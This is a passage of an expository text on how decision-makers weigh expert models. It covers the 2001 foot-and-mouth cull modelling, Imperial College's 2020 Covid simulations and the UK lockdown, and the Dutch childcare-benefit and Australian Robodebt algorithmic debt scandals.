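| Scenario | Farms losing livestock | Length in days |
|---|---|---|
| The actual epidemic | 10,598 | 220 |
| No contiguous cull | 13,145 (9,499–16,188) | 346 |
| Cull of the lowest-risk neighbours | 11,405 (9,105–13,186) | 234 |
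| Cull of randomly chosen neighbours | 10,413 (8,504–11,796) | 208 |
| Cull of all neighbours | 9,223 (7,525–11,040) | 195 |

On these figures, without the contiguous cull, about 24% more farms would have been lost and the epidemic would have lasted four months longer. The University of Warwick's *Impact*, a page about Keeling's research, claims that more than three times as many farms would have suffered if vets had culled animals only on infected farms. But that scenario also excludes a traditional measure that the critics supported, the slaughter of herds known to have had contact with the disease.

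### Why the outcome cannot settle the dispute

Britain had only one epidemic, and its size fits either side's account. The actual total of 10,598 farms is well within the model's range for an epidemic with no contiguous cull.

The effect of the contiguous cull is also hard to isolate because several other things changed at about the same time. Within about a week, the government began the 3 km sheep cull, let vets slaughter herds on suspicion alone and brought in the army to organise the work. The share of infected farms cleared within 24 hours rose from 14% before 27 March to 51% afterwards. Any of these changes could have helped control the epidemic, and no comparable region went without the contiguous cull.

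Simulations cannot fully separate the effect of the cull from the effects of other measures, because the modellers estimated their settings from the same epidemic. Suppose farmers disinfected their boots and lorries more carefully in April, and this slowed the virus. In a model that leaves out disinfection, the improvement may appear to come from the cull, and the model will then overestimate how bad the epidemic would have been without culling.

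King told a parliamentary committee that the Imperial forecast of 29 March had matched later events well. The matching curve assumed that vets would meet the 24-hour target for infected farms and the 48-hour target for neighbouring ones. They met the first on about half of infected farms and the second on 45% of neighbouring ones, and they never culled about a seventh of the neighbouring farms on their list. Cases still fell faster than forecast at first, so either the model overestimated how much culling was needed or something else was also reducing cases.

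The Imperial team drew a different lesson. It later estimated that meeting both targets from 1 April would have reduced the number of infected farms by 16% and culled farms by 30%. Neil Ferguson, a member of the team, said in Scientific American's *Aggressive Culling Could Have Saved More Animals from Foot and Mouth* that the work "clearly shows the need" for fast and complete culling on neighbouring farms. This estimate also comes from modelling, so it cannot be used to answer critics who doubt the assumptions.

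### What the modelling teams had in common

The ministry's own modellers, the Imperial team and the Cambridge team each worked out the 17% figure separately. The teams also agreed that the existing measures would fail and that culling neighbours would help. Modellers have since cited this agreement as support for the policy, but the teams had a lot in common:

- They used the ministry's records of the same outbreak. Vets had declared nine-tenths of infected farms from visible signs, and when laboratories tested samples from such farms, 22% came back negative, although some of those farms may still have had the virus.
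- The background data on farms came from official lists with known errors, including too many sheep in Wales. One modeller told Christley and colleagues that the people who kept the database would not care if it put a farm in the North Sea.
- They inferred how the virus spread largely from the distance between cases. The ministry classed 78% of cases as "local spread", which meant only that another infected farm was within 3 km.
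- They compared a narrow range of policies.

The third point may be the most important. The risk of infection falls with distance whether the virus travels on the wind, on boots or on lorries, so a distance factor in a model can fit any of these routes. But if people and vehicles were carrying the virus, strict disinfection might have protected neighbouring farms without killing their animals. Three teams that fitted curves to the same distances could all have missed the difference.

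The models differed in some ways. Donaldson says that the Imperial model left out differences between species and assumed that a whole herd caught the virus at once and gave off as much of it as possible until slaughter. Keeling's model distinguished cattle from sheep and large herds from small ones, and its results still supported the cull. The agreement is therefore evidence that the conclusion did not depend on ignoring species, but much weaker evidence that it did not depend on errors in the records the models shared.

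### The arithmetic of a second opinion

As in Goldman's case of two experts, an official can be more confident when independent advisers agree. If two such advisers are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time, so their agreement raises the official's confidence from 80% to 94%.

If the second adviser repeats the first on a random half of questions, both are right 72% of the time, halfway between 80% and 64%, and both are wrong 12% of the time, halfway between 20% and 4%. When they agree, they are right 72 times out of 84, or 86% of the time, so the second opinion raises the official's confidence by 6 percentage points instead of 14.

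Adding more advisers does not solve the problem if they all rely on the same data. Four independent advisers who are each right 80% of the time will be right 99.6% of the time when they all agree. But suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared data are bad enough to mislead everyone, and that each adviser is still right 80% of the time overall. Two advisers who agree will then be right 86% of the time, and four will be right only 85% of the time. The figure falls because four advisers with sound data will sometimes disagree, whereas bad data always make them unanimous.

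Nobody knows the true figures for 2001, but one opinion based on different evidence was probably more useful to ministers than a fourth model of the same records. Scientists at Pirbright gave them such an opinion, based on experiments showing how much virus each species gives off and how much it takes to infect an animal. Donaldson and Kitching accepted the 24-hour target, which had worked in earlier outbreaks, but strongly opposed the 48-hour one.

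The modellers also lacked a track record that could justify dismissing this objection. According to *The model crisis*, Roy Anderson, who led the Imperial team, and Ferguson had earlier modelled mad cow disease, which cattle caught from contaminated feed. That work was little evidence of how well they could model a virus that spreads between farms within days. Warwick's page describes 2001 as probably the first time a government had used such models to guide policy during an epidemic, and the fitting as "somewhat ad-hoc".

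### Local evidence and habit

Donaldson proposed treating sheep and cattle differently. Vets would kill sheep exposed to the virus, because the disease is easy to miss in sheep. Cattle show obvious signs, so vets could inspect them often and slaughter a herd only if it fell ill. A group of vets in Devon proposed something similar in a letter to the government, and warned that the county was close to "civil war".

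The proposal had a serious weakness in March. It needed many more inspections, and Cumbria did not have enough vets even for its existing patrols. Tildesley and colleagues also report that cattle farms were at higher risk than sheep farms, so a missed case could do serious harm. The plan was more practical by 26 April, when the ministry had more vets and began letting them spare some cattle and rare sheep after assessing the risk. Vets in Wales had made such assessments from the start because the Welsh rural affairs minister insisted on it.

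An official who could not follow the models or the virology could still have asked a vet what he knew about a particular farm that was missing from the model. In Devon, some farms bordered an infected farm but kept their livestock on land that did not border it. The model placed each farm at a single point, so it could not represent this. Another person could confirm it with a map and a visit, and it clearly lowered the risk. This is the kind of specific missing fact that justifies an exception under Lange's fourth condition.

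"We have always beaten this disease by culling infected herds and their contacts" is a different kind of reason. It may reflect real experience, but mainly of the 1967–68 epidemic, which mostly affected cattle. In 2001 the virus was spreading in sheep, in which it was much harder to detect by looking for signs of illness. The vets' usual approach, like the modellers' methods, was therefore being used in conditions where it hadn't been tested.

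The ministry could also have tested the vets' judgment. Laboratories confirmed 90% to 95% of diagnoses from some control centres but only 30% to 50% from others. A negative result does not prove that the vet was wrong, but differences this large were a good reason to trust some centres more than others. Another test would have been to follow the farms that vets chose to spare. If 3 in 100 later caught the virus, rather than the 17 that the models implied, the vets were probably seeing something that the models missed, whereas a rate of 17 in 100 would mean that their exemptions were no better than chance.

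Local discretion can also go wrong. Tildesley and colleagues found that the precautionary culls fell mainly on small sheep farms at low risk, and estimated that poor targeting led to the loss of an extra 1,000 to 2,000 farms. One reason may be that owners of prize cattle resisted most fiercely. Officials cannot infer a farm's disease risk from an exemption its owner won by resisting.

The modellers' later work also supports varying the cull by region. For an outbreak starting in Cumbria, with prompt slaughter, Tildesley and colleagues estimate that a contiguous cull would reduce the average number of farms lost from 9,207 to 6,018. For one starting in Norfolk, where livestock are sparse, it would raise the average from 28 to 29. A single national rule therefore made little sense even on the modellers' own assumptions, although it was much easier to announce and enforce in a crisis.

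### What the inquiries recommended

The inquiries disagreed on whether the cull had worked. The Lessons to be Learned Inquiry accepted that it had helped to control the disease. A draft report by a European Parliament committee called this "controversial and doubtful", according to The Independent's *Cull of 6.5m animals 'may not have affected' spread of foot-and-mouth*.

The Lessons to be Learned Inquiry recommended that the government keep the power to cull animals as a precaution, but use it only where "well-informed veterinary and scientific advice" justified it. It also recommended having emergency vaccination ready as an alternative and letting local people make decisions wherever possible. The inquiry said the ministry should maintain a standing scientific committee, so that it would not have to assemble one during an epidemic, as it had in 2001. The Royal Society, Britain's national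 academy of science, concluded that it was "not satisfactory" to rely on models developed during an outbreak. If models are built beforehand, virologists and vets can at least point out flaws while there is time to fix them.

The ministry's interim plan of 2002 kept both slaughter targets but made the one for neighbouring farms subject to veterinary judgment. It also promised a national ban on moving livestock as soon as vets confirmed a first case. Mark Woolhouse, one of the government's academic advisers, had estimated from an early model that a ban on 20 February 2001, three days before the actual one, might have reduced the size of the epidemic by a third to a half.

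## The Imperial College model and the British lockdown of 2020

On 16 March 2020, a team at Imperial College London published a simulation in which the new coronavirus killed about half a million people in Great Britain if nobody did anything. The government advised people that day to keep their distance, and a week later it ordered them to stay at home. Neil Ferguson, who led the team, had also worked on the foot-and-mouth forecasts of 2001. This time, outsiders later obtained the program and tested it in several ways. Their results show what a minister could have learned from each test, and whether she could have learned it in time.

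### What Report 9 simulated

For *Report 9*, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) adapted a program their team had developed to plan for influenza pandemics. The program, later named CovidSim, fills a map of the country with simulated people whose ages and households match the census, and assigns them to schools and workplaces of realistic sizes. Infected people can pass on the virus at home, at school, at work or through chance contacts nearby.

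The team based its main assumptions about the virus on early data from China. It assumed that each infected person would infect an average of 2.4 others when nobody was immune, a figure known as the *basic reproduction number*, or R0. It also assumed that about 0.9% of infected people would die, with a plausible range of 0.4% to 1.4%. For other settings, the team guessed how people would behave, for example that half of households would obey a request to quarantine.

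| Scenario for Great Britain | Deaths | Peak need for intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| No measures and no change in behaviour | 510,000 | Over 30 times capacity |
| Mitigation: the sick and their households stay at home and over-70s keep their distance, for about three months | About 250,000 | At least 8 times capacity |
| Suppression: the sick and their households stay at home, and everyone keeps their distance and schools close whenever cases rise, over two years | 8,700 to 39,000 | Within capacity |

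Ferguson and colleagues called the first scenario unlikely because people would change their behaviour even without orders. They recommended suppression and warned that distancing would have to be in force at least two-thirds of the time until a vaccine arrived, perhaps 18 months later.

Anyone could roughly check the 510,000 figure without the program. In the simulation, 81% of people caught the virus. In a population of 65 million, that gives about 470,000 deaths if 0.9% of those infected die. The 81% is also close to the 88% given by a textbook equation for the share infected, z = 1 − e^(−R0 × z), when R0 is 2.4. A minister could therefore conclude that an uncontrolled epidemic would kill hundreds of thousands of people without trusting an opaque program, but she had to trust it on how much each measure would help, because that depended on thousands of simulated contacts moving from classrooms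 and offices into homes.

### How far it moved the government

Ministers' main source of advice was the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), although Report 9 is often described as the reason for the lockdown. In the second report of the public inquiry into the pandemic, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, Hallett (2025) explains that a SAGE subgroup compared models from Imperial, the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, Warwick, Exeter and elsewhere before passing on its conclusions.

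Much of the new information in mid-March came from hospitals. Ferguson and colleagues wrote that they had rejected mitigation only "in the last few days", after they doubled their estimate of the need for intensive care based on experience in Italy and Britain, and the health service became surer how many beds it could add. A minister could understand why both facts mattered without a simulation.

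The report also did not model the lockdown that followed. Its strictest package reduced contacts at work by only a quarter, and the team noted that a complete lockdown would go further. The report therefore supported the advice of 16 March more directly than the order of 23 March. John Edmunds, a modeller at the London School, told the inquiry that his colleagues had been slow to study lockdowns because they did not know whether they were politically acceptable. Ministers who wanted evidence before considering a lockdown may have had to wait for it because modellers did not know whether ministers would accept one.

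### Rerunning the code

Imperial did not publish the model's code with the report, and critics complained that nobody outside the college could inspect it. When a version later appeared, programmers called it old, poorly documented and badly organised. They also objected that it could produce different results from the same inputs.

Some variation is deliberate, because the program uses random numbers to decide who infects whom. *The effect of school closures on COVID mortality* (Rice, Wynne et al., 2020) found that this randomness changed total deaths by about 5% and the date of the peak by about five days. But a program given the same random numbers should produce the same results every time, and Imperial's developers had to rewrite the part that linked households to schools and workplaces to ensure this. Variation of a few per cent could not have turned 510,000 deaths into 50,000. The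 complaint was still reasonable, because messy code can hide worse faults, and outsiders could not rule them out.

Stephen Eglen, a researcher at Cambridge, tested the published code for CODECHECK, a service he co-founded that reruns the programs behind scientific papers. According to the University of Cambridge, his results were identical to Ferguson's from the same code, and mostly within 5% of Report 9's figures. He used the reworked program, not the one that had produced the report in March, and did not review the epidemiology. Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Uncertainty on Predictions of the CovidSim Epidemiological Code*, later ran the original program and reproduced the report's results exactly, but only on one cloud-computing service; their attempts on a Linux machine failed.

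After this reproduction, a minister could have been confident that the figures came from the program and that nobody had miscopied a table. But if a mistake in the code had doubled the projected deaths, Eglen would have got the same doubled figures.

The certificate came within three months of the report, far too late to inform the decision. But rerunning the code took little time compared with preparing it for release. The underlying program dated from 2005 and 2006, so Imperial could have tidied and published it years before anyone needed it, and an outsider could then have rerun the March version within days.

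### Varying the assumptions

*Sensitivity analysis* measures how much a model's output changes when its inputs change. Edeling and colleagues counted 940 inputs in CovidSim, many of them irrelevant in 2020, such as settings for vaccination. With advice from the Imperial team, they varied 60 and narrowed them to the 19 that mattered most. They then ran the program 3,000 times for each of two suppression scenarios, with different values for the 19 inputs in each run.

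In one scenario, the uncertainty tripled between the inputs and the predicted deaths, so if the inputs typically varied by 10% of their average values, the predicted deaths varied by about 30%. This is the source of the widely quoted figure of 300%. In the other scenario, the uncertainty doubled. Three inputs accounted for roughly half to two-thirds of the variation in predicted deaths: the time before an infected person becomes infectious, how well social distancing works, and how quickly sick people isolate themselves. The last two depend on people's behaviour, about which there was hardly any evidence in March.

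The new runs suggest that Report 9 understated the danger, though critics have used the 300% figure to suggest that the model exaggerated it. For the scenario in which Report 9 gave 8,700 deaths, the average across the new runs was almost twice as high, and a few runs gave five or six times as many. A minister who saw these results would have learned that suppression might save far fewer lives than the report's table implied, and that she should find out quickly whether people were keeping apart.

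Edeling and colleagues also tested the model against the actual deaths. In both scenarios the simulated epidemic started too slowly, and the range of predictions did not capture the real death toll well. They added that Report 9 had never claimed its settings would match the coming months.

Their paper was ready in January 2021, ten months after the lockdown. The full analysis needed a supercomputer and could not have been done in a week, but a smaller one could have. Ferguson and colleagues had tried several values of R0 and of the death rate, and found that the ranking of the policies hardly changed. They could have varied compliance in the same way. They could not have validated the program against British deaths, because very few had happened. Before the decision, it had been tested only on influenza, and children spread much more of influenza than they do of Covid.

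### Small errors in a growth rate

The model's slow start matters because epidemics grow by multiplication. The table shows how many new infections there would be on later days if there were 1,000 today and the daily number doubled every five, four or three days.

| Doubling time | Growth per day | After 1 week | After 3 weeks | After 5 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 15% | 2,600 | 18,000 | 128,000 |
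| 4 days | 19% | 3,400 | 38,000 | 431,000 |
| 3 days | 26% | 5,000 | 128,000 | 3,250,000 |

After one week, the first two epidemics are hard to tell apart, especially if few people are being tested. After five weeks, the second is more than three times as large. (The last figure is too high for a real country, where the virus would begin to run out of people to infect.)

The error looks smaller when expressed in days. If hospitals can just cope with 128,000 infections a day, the limit is 35 days away with a five-day doubling time, 28 with a four-day one and 21 with a three-day one. Ferguson and colleagues estimated that new measures take two to three weeks to show up in hospital admissions, so the minister has at least two weeks to decide if infections double every five days, but may already be too late if they double every three.

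Report 9 assumed a doubling time of five days for the infections that seeded the epidemic. In a statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), Ferguson put the true doubling time in mid-March at 3.7 to 4.2 days and said that the report's scenarios had covered this range. Hallett quotes a July 2020 note in which Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote that Prime Minister Boris Johnson, who had to use such figures, "struggled with the whole concept of doubling times".

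### Rerunning March with a higher number

Rice and colleagues, a group of physicists at Edinburgh, asked what ministers could have learned from CovidSim with the information available in March. They concluded that it would have forecast the first wave well if the Imperial team had started the simulated epidemic earlier and set R0 at 3 to 3.5, rather than at 2.6 or below as in Report 9.

This makes the model look better than it did in the validation by Edeling and colleagues, who kept to the report's own values of R0. With better inputs, the program could evidently describe the epidemic. But Rice and colleagues chose those inputs after seeing deaths up to June, and set the simulation to reach about 15,600 deaths by 9 April. A program with so many adjustable settings can match one rising curve fairly easily, and they acknowledged that other changes might have fitted the data too. The model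 was capable of a good forecast, but nobody in March could have known which setting would produce it.

Rice and colleagues submitted their study at the end of June. It found that adding school and university closures to the other measures in the mitigation scenario raised the final death toll from about 260,000 to 350,000. The closures more than halved deaths in the first wave, but they left more young people without immunity, and these people then spread the virus to older people once restrictions ended. Only this part of the study could have helped a minister before the lockdown, because the same pattern was already in the tables of Report 9, where few people noticed it.

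The school result holds only if restrictions end after a few months and no vaccine arrives. Britain began vaccinating in December 2020, so postponing infections saved lives that were lost in the simulation. A minister who knew about the result in March would have seen that her choice depended heavily on how soon a vaccine was likely, which was a question for vaccine specialists rather than CovidSim.

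### Deciding before the numbers were good

Supporters of the lockdown can accept nearly all these criticisms. The case for suppression did not require an accurate death toll. Under the best mitigation plan, hospitals would have needed at least eight times as many intensive care beds as they had. Even if the team had overestimated the need fourfold, hospitals would have needed twice as many. The inputs that later proved wrong, R0 and the starting date, had made the epidemic look slower than it was. Under the cost-loss rule, waiting for better evidence is also harder to justify when delay adds to the damage, and infections were doubling about every four days. The government could lift restrictions after three weeks if they proved needless, but it could not undo infections.

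This is a good argument for acting in March, but a weaker one for keeping restrictions in place for months, since by then the government could measure how fast the virus was spreading and how people were behaving.

The argument is weakest on voluntary behaviour. In *Disregard of the empirical; optimism of the will*, Campbell and Dowd (2022) dismiss the projection of 510,000 deaths as the result of a "zero probability event", because people would never have carried on as normal while hospitals overflowed. They are right that this was the wrong comparison for judging a lockdown, though Ferguson and colleagues had themselves called the scenario unlikely and based their recommendation on the comparison with mitigation. But the mitigation scenario also left out most of the precautions that frightened people would take without being told to. If people had already cut their contacts sharply by 23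 March, the order to stay at home had less effect.

How much less is still in dispute. An article in UnHerd (2025) cites a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of other studies, in which lockdowns reduced Covid deaths by just over 3% on average. Such comparisons have the same weakness as the forecasts in the wage-subsidy example. Governments often imposed lockdowns because their epidemics were getting worse, which can make lockdowns look useless even where they worked.

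The inquiry concluded nearly the opposite, saying that modelling had "established" that a lockdown a week earlier would have cut deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000. A reduction of this size is not absurd, because if infections double every four days, bringing every measure forward by a week means starting with 70% fewer infections. But the head of the Office for Statistics Regulation objected in a letter of February 2026, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, that "established" overstated the certainty. Ferguson had also confirmed to the regulator that the model brought forward the voluntary measures of 16 March as well as the lockdown, so the 23,000 was not an estimate of the effect of an earlier lockdown alone.

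Ben Connah, the inquiry's secretary, conceded the first point in his reply, *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, but stood by the finding that the lockdown should have come a week earlier, which also rested on other evidence. The inquiry had presented a model with too much confidence, even though it had years to study the use of models and wrote a chapter on how ministers misread them.

### The missing half of the calculation

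Ferguson and colleagues wrote that they had not considered the economic or ethical implications of either strategy. That was reasonable for epidemiologists, provided someone else considered them, but according to Hallett, nobody did so adequately. The government had no economic counterpart to SAGE, and the Treasury had no model of how a pandemic would affect the economy. Its chief economic adviser, Clare Lombardelli, told the inquiry that the Treasury had no estimate of the economic cost, in jobs or output, of imposing a lockdown or of not imposing one. She blamed the many unknowns, above all how people would behave.

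The gap could have changed the decision. Suppose, with invented figures, that suppression would cost £150 billion more than mitigation, and that the government would spend up to £1 million to prevent a death. Suppression is then worthwhile if it prevents over 150,000 more deaths than mitigation. On the figures in Report 9, it would prevent at least 211,000 more. But if voluntary caution would have halved deaths under mitigation to 125,000, suppression could have prevented at most 125,000 more, too few to be worthwhile. This calculation also omits harms that aren't financial, such as to children who miss months of school and may never fully catch up.

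Economists could not have produced a reliable estimate in a week either, but they could have worked out the break-even point, as above, and shown ministers which assumptions would reverse the answer. They would have had to include the cost of inaction, because frightened customers stay away from shops even without a lockdown. The Treasury still left this out in September 2020, when a briefing for the chancellor described a proposed short lockdown as "catastrophic" for the economy without analysing what would happen if the virus spread unchecked.

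### What the inquiry found about advice

Hallett thought that SAGE had worked well overall. Its minutes gave ministers a single agreed view, and Graham Medley, who co-chaired the modelling subgroup, estimated that reaching agreement took two days at most. Ferguson told the inquiry about a longer delay. His team published an estimate of the virus's death rate on 11 February, but the subgroup waited for comparable figures from other groups and did not report an estimate until after 1 March. Independent estimates are worth having, but nearly three weeks is a long time to wait for them in an epidemic. The subgroup could have passed on the first estimate at once, marked as unconfirmed.

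The agreed view also hid disagreement. Mark Woolhouse, the Edinburgh epidemiologist who had advised the government in 2001, said that leaving out minority opinions gave ministers too few options. Hallett preferred to keep the consensus but wanted future minutes to record how confident the group is and why it is unsure. She also found that ministers often mistook scenarios, which describe what would happen under certain assumptions, for forecasts of what will happen. In autumn 2020, the government used worst-case scenarios to justify a second lockdown, and when these did not come true, the press attacked the modellers for failed predictions.

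Ministers told the public that they were "following the science", using some version of the phrase at 15 of the 30 press conferences between 17 March and 17 April. Hallett criticised the phrase for obscuring ministers' responsibility for the decisions. For most of that time, the public could read little of the science. Report 9 was public from the day it was finished, but SAGE's usual practice was to release its papers only after an emergency had ended. The first batch came out on 20 March, and the minutes on 29 May. Vallance, who pressed for their release, said they should have been public from the beginning. Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer, agreed that advice should normally be published but warned against always naming the scientists, some of whom had received abuse and threats.

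The inquiry recommended that in future emergencies governments publish scientific, economic and social advice as early as possible, with exceptions for matters such as national security and personal safety. The UK Government (2026) responded that it would try to publish SAGE's papers and minutes as soon as practicable. It made no such specific promise about economic advice, and said that the government of the day should weigh the risks of publishing against factors that include "public opinion". Public opinion is a poor reason for secrecy, because people most need to examine the advice behind measures they oppose. Neither the recommendation nor the response mentions computer code, so a future government could publish every paper on time and still leave outsiders unable to run the model.

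## Benefit fraud systems in the Netherlands and Australia

In the 2010s, the Dutch and Australian governments used computers to help decide which people to pursue over benefit payments, and both wrongly demanded repayment from large numbers of people. Dutch caseworkers could not see why the computer had given a family a high risk score. The Australian formula was so simple that anyone with a few payslips could have found its error, yet the government used it for more than four years.

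### How the Dutch model chose families

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit as an advance, based on their own estimate of the year's income. The state checks the details later and reclaims any overpayment. In 2013, after news broke that a Bulgarian gang had collected other benefits using false addresses, the government promised stricter checks before payment. That year, the tax service's benefits office began using a risk model to choose which applications to check.

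According to *Belastingdienst/Toeslagen De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority, the office trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications. The resulting scorecard gave points for several dozen indicators, such as the distance between a family's home and the nursery. Each month the computer used the scorecard to give every application a risk score between 0 and 1, and caseworkers checked the 100 highest-scoring applications by hand. The office also said that it checked, in principle, every application above 0.8. During a check, the office could hold back the payment and ask the parents for documents.

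The caseworker knew that the computer had selected an application but not which indicators had raised its score. She could not tell whether to check the nursery's address or the family's income, or whether the score was high for some harmless reason. She also could not explain the selection to a parent who asked.

The office could easily have fixed this by showing caseworkers the three or four indicators that had added most to a score, since the scorecard listed the points for each one. However, people who review a computer's output often miss errors even when they have such explanations.

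It could also have tested the model without explaining it, by mixing high-scoring applications with randomly chosen ones and not telling caseworkers which were which. Suppose the caseworkers found mistakes in 60 of 100 high-scoring applications and 10 of 100 random ones. This would show that the model was good at finding mistakes, but not that it was good at finding fraud. Its training examples were labelled only as correct or incorrect, so it could give a parent who had misread a form the same score as one who had forged a contract.

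### The part played by nationality

One indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch. The benefits office said it had used the indicator since 2013, but the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens could confirm this only from March 2016, because nobody had documented the model's earlier training. The office's director said that being foreign raised the score but could not produce a high score by itself. The office dropped the indicator in October 2018, after retraining showed that it no longer helped to predict mistakes.

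Nationality has some legal relevance, because most foreigners can claim the benefit only if they have a valid residence permit. But the model had no indicator for lawful residence, so it also gave higher scores to foreigners who were entitled to the benefit. The regulator found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

The model treated a Dutch citizen with a second nationality as Dutch, but officials looked up second nationalities when they investigated suspected organised fraud. In July 2013 one of them requested monthly figures on applicants' nationalities to look for unusual increases. He later deleted his queries, citing privacy law, so the regulator could not establish how often anyone had run them or what anyone had done with the results.

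The tax service also misinformed the regulator. In July 2017 it wrote that it held no data on Dutch applicants' second nationalities and did not use nationality to select people for checks. In April 2019 the director admitted that this was wrong or incomplete. The regulator fined the tax service €2.75 million over its handling of nationality, and later fined the finance ministry €3.7 million for a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters, according to DutchNews (2022).

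Removing the citizenship indicator could not have made the selection even-handed. NL Times's *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022) reports that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights studied applications from 2014 and 2018 and found that parents of foreign descent were on average up to twice as likely to face checks. Many people of foreign descent are Dutch citizens, so the indicator cannot fully explain this disparity. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how a seemingly neutral feature, such as a postcode, can act as a proxy for ethnicity. Income may have had a similar effect. DutchReview's *Dutch tax authorities specifically targeted low-income individuals for fraud*, citing the broadcaster RTL Nieuws, reports that households with incomes below €20,000 received 82.3% of the 1,000 highest scores.

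### A year's benefit for one mistake

A high score led only to a check, and most of the harm came from what officials did when they found something wrong. *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), the 2020 report of the Parlementaire ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag, explains that the benefits office reclaimed the whole year's benefit if a signature was missing or the parents had not paid their full share of the nursery's fees. This parliamentary committee questioned ministers and senior officials under oath.

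As an invented example, suppose a year of childcare cost €11,500. The state paid €10,000, and the parents paid only €1,300 of their €1,500 share. If the office had reduced the benefit in proportion to the fees actually paid, the parents would have had to repay about €174. Under the all-or-nothing rule, they had to repay the full €10,000, which they had already spent on the nursery. The poorest parents usually faced the largest demands because they received the largest benefits.

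Parents could normally ask to repay what they could afford for two years, after which the tax service stopped actively collecting the rest. A family that owed €10,000 and could spare €50 a month would pay €1,200. But if officials blamed the debt on intent or gross negligence, the family had to repay everything in 24 equal instalments, or €417 a month in this example. If the family fell behind, the tax service could seize its car or force the sale of its home.

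Officials applied this label to between 25,000 and 35,000 people from 2012 to 2019. The government later examined a sample and judged that 94% of the labels were unjustified by current standards, in some cases because nobody had properly recorded the reason. A 2016 memo proposed giving the label automatically to parents who owed more than €3,000, so that staff could quickly clear 7,000 requests for easier terms. The committee could not find out what happened to the proposal.

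Some of the worst cases came from a special anti-fraud team that investigated childcare agencies. The benefits office stopped payments to all the parents who used a suspect agency before examining any family individually. Senior officials said 80% of such parents were at fault and 20% were innocent, but they had no data behind these figures. Even if the figures were right, stopping payments to 300 families would punish 60 innocent ones. In the best-known case, CAF 11, investigators had concluded that the agency had committed no fraud. The team sometimes looked up the model's scores for the families but did not use them to choose its cases, so a more accurate model would have done little to help these parents.

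### Averaging a year's pay

Australia's Robodebt scheme was meant to recover money from people who had under-reported their earnings while on benefits. A person's benefit depended on their earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office's records gave their income for the year. The Department of Human Services used a method called *income averaging*, which divided the yearly figure by the number of fortnights and treated the result as the person's actual earnings in each one.

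In an invented example, a person works for the first half of the year, loses the job and lawfully claims benefits for the second half. The full benefit is A$600 a fortnight, and a claimant loses 50 cents of it for each dollar earned above A$150.

| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Benefit paid | A$0 | A$600 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
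| Benefit due on averaged earnings | Not claimed | A$175 |
| Supposed overpayment | None | A$425 |

The person earned A$26,000 in the year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. That is A$850 above the limit, so the formula reduces the benefit by A$425 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, producing a debt of A$5,525. The person reported everything correctly and owes nothing.

Averaging can also miss real overpayments. Under the same rules, someone who claims all year and hides earnings of A$300 every other fortnight receives A$75 too much each time, or A$975 in total. Their average earnings are exactly A$150 a fortnight, so the formula finds no debt.

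The method works for people with steady pay. Peter Whiteford, who analysed it for the public inquiry into the scheme, pointed out in The Conversation that many people on benefits don't have steady pay. The method is especially likely to give wrong results for students, because the academic year and the tax year begin at different times.

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019. The government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business, and collected just over A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). The *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives a higher figure of more than 500,000 victims.

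### Unable to check and failing to check

A Dutch caseworker could not judge a risk score because her employer withheld the information she needed. An Australian official could have tested income averaging in an afternoon by applying it to ten former claimants whose fortnightly earnings the department already knew. If one of them had been a student with a summer job, that case would probably have exposed the error.

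These faults need different remedies. When officials cannot understand a score, the government can show them the main reasons for it, test it on random cases and forbid penalties based on the score alone. If officials could check a method but don't, the government needs to make somebody responsible for testing it before the first letter goes out, and give that person the power to stop its use. Publishing the Robodebt formula would have achieved little, because its flaw was already known. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, notes that the scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 and continued for almost three more years.

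The Dutch government also failed to check things it could have checked. Anyone could have seen that reclaiming €10,000 for a shortfall of €200 was excessive, even without understanding a risk model.

### Who knew, and what they did

The Dutch rules were harsh from the start. In 2004 the Council of State, which advises on bills and includes the country's highest court for benefit disputes, recommended a clause allowing exceptions in cases of hardship. The cabinet refused, arguing that the benefits office would have to work like a machine and exceptions would be sand in the gears. Parliament accepted this. In a speech presenting the findings of a second parliamentary inquiry, its chair, Michiel van Nispen, also blamed lawmakers for leaving a crucial article on repayment unclear (van Nispen, 2024).

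The law did not explicitly require all-or-nothing repayment. In 2009 the government's lawyer advised the benefits office to assess each case individually and saw room for proportionate reductions, but said the strict reading was arguable. The office chose the strict reading and defended it in court. When the Council of State upheld it, officials told ministers they no longer had a choice.

The court that officials relied on about the law had itself relied on the tax service about the consequences. The court's chairman, Bart Jan van Ettekoven, later said that the tax service had always told the judges it would arrange affordable repayments, according to NL Times' *Dutch gov't severely criticized in parliamentary hearings on benefits scandal* (2023). Ministers who took the rulings as independent confirmation that the policy was acceptable were therefore mistaken, because the rulings rested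 partly on the tax service's own assurances.

The parliamentary committee describes many chances to stop the large repayments. In 2012, Frans Weekers, the junior finance minister, initially wanted parents in one case to pay only their missing contribution, but he dropped this position after a court ruling. In late 2014 his successor, Eric Wiebes, supported a similar change and offered to raise it with the social affairs minister, Lodewijk Asscher, but he forgot and his officials did not remind him. Asscher had received several warnings about large repayments but never learned how many parents faced them.

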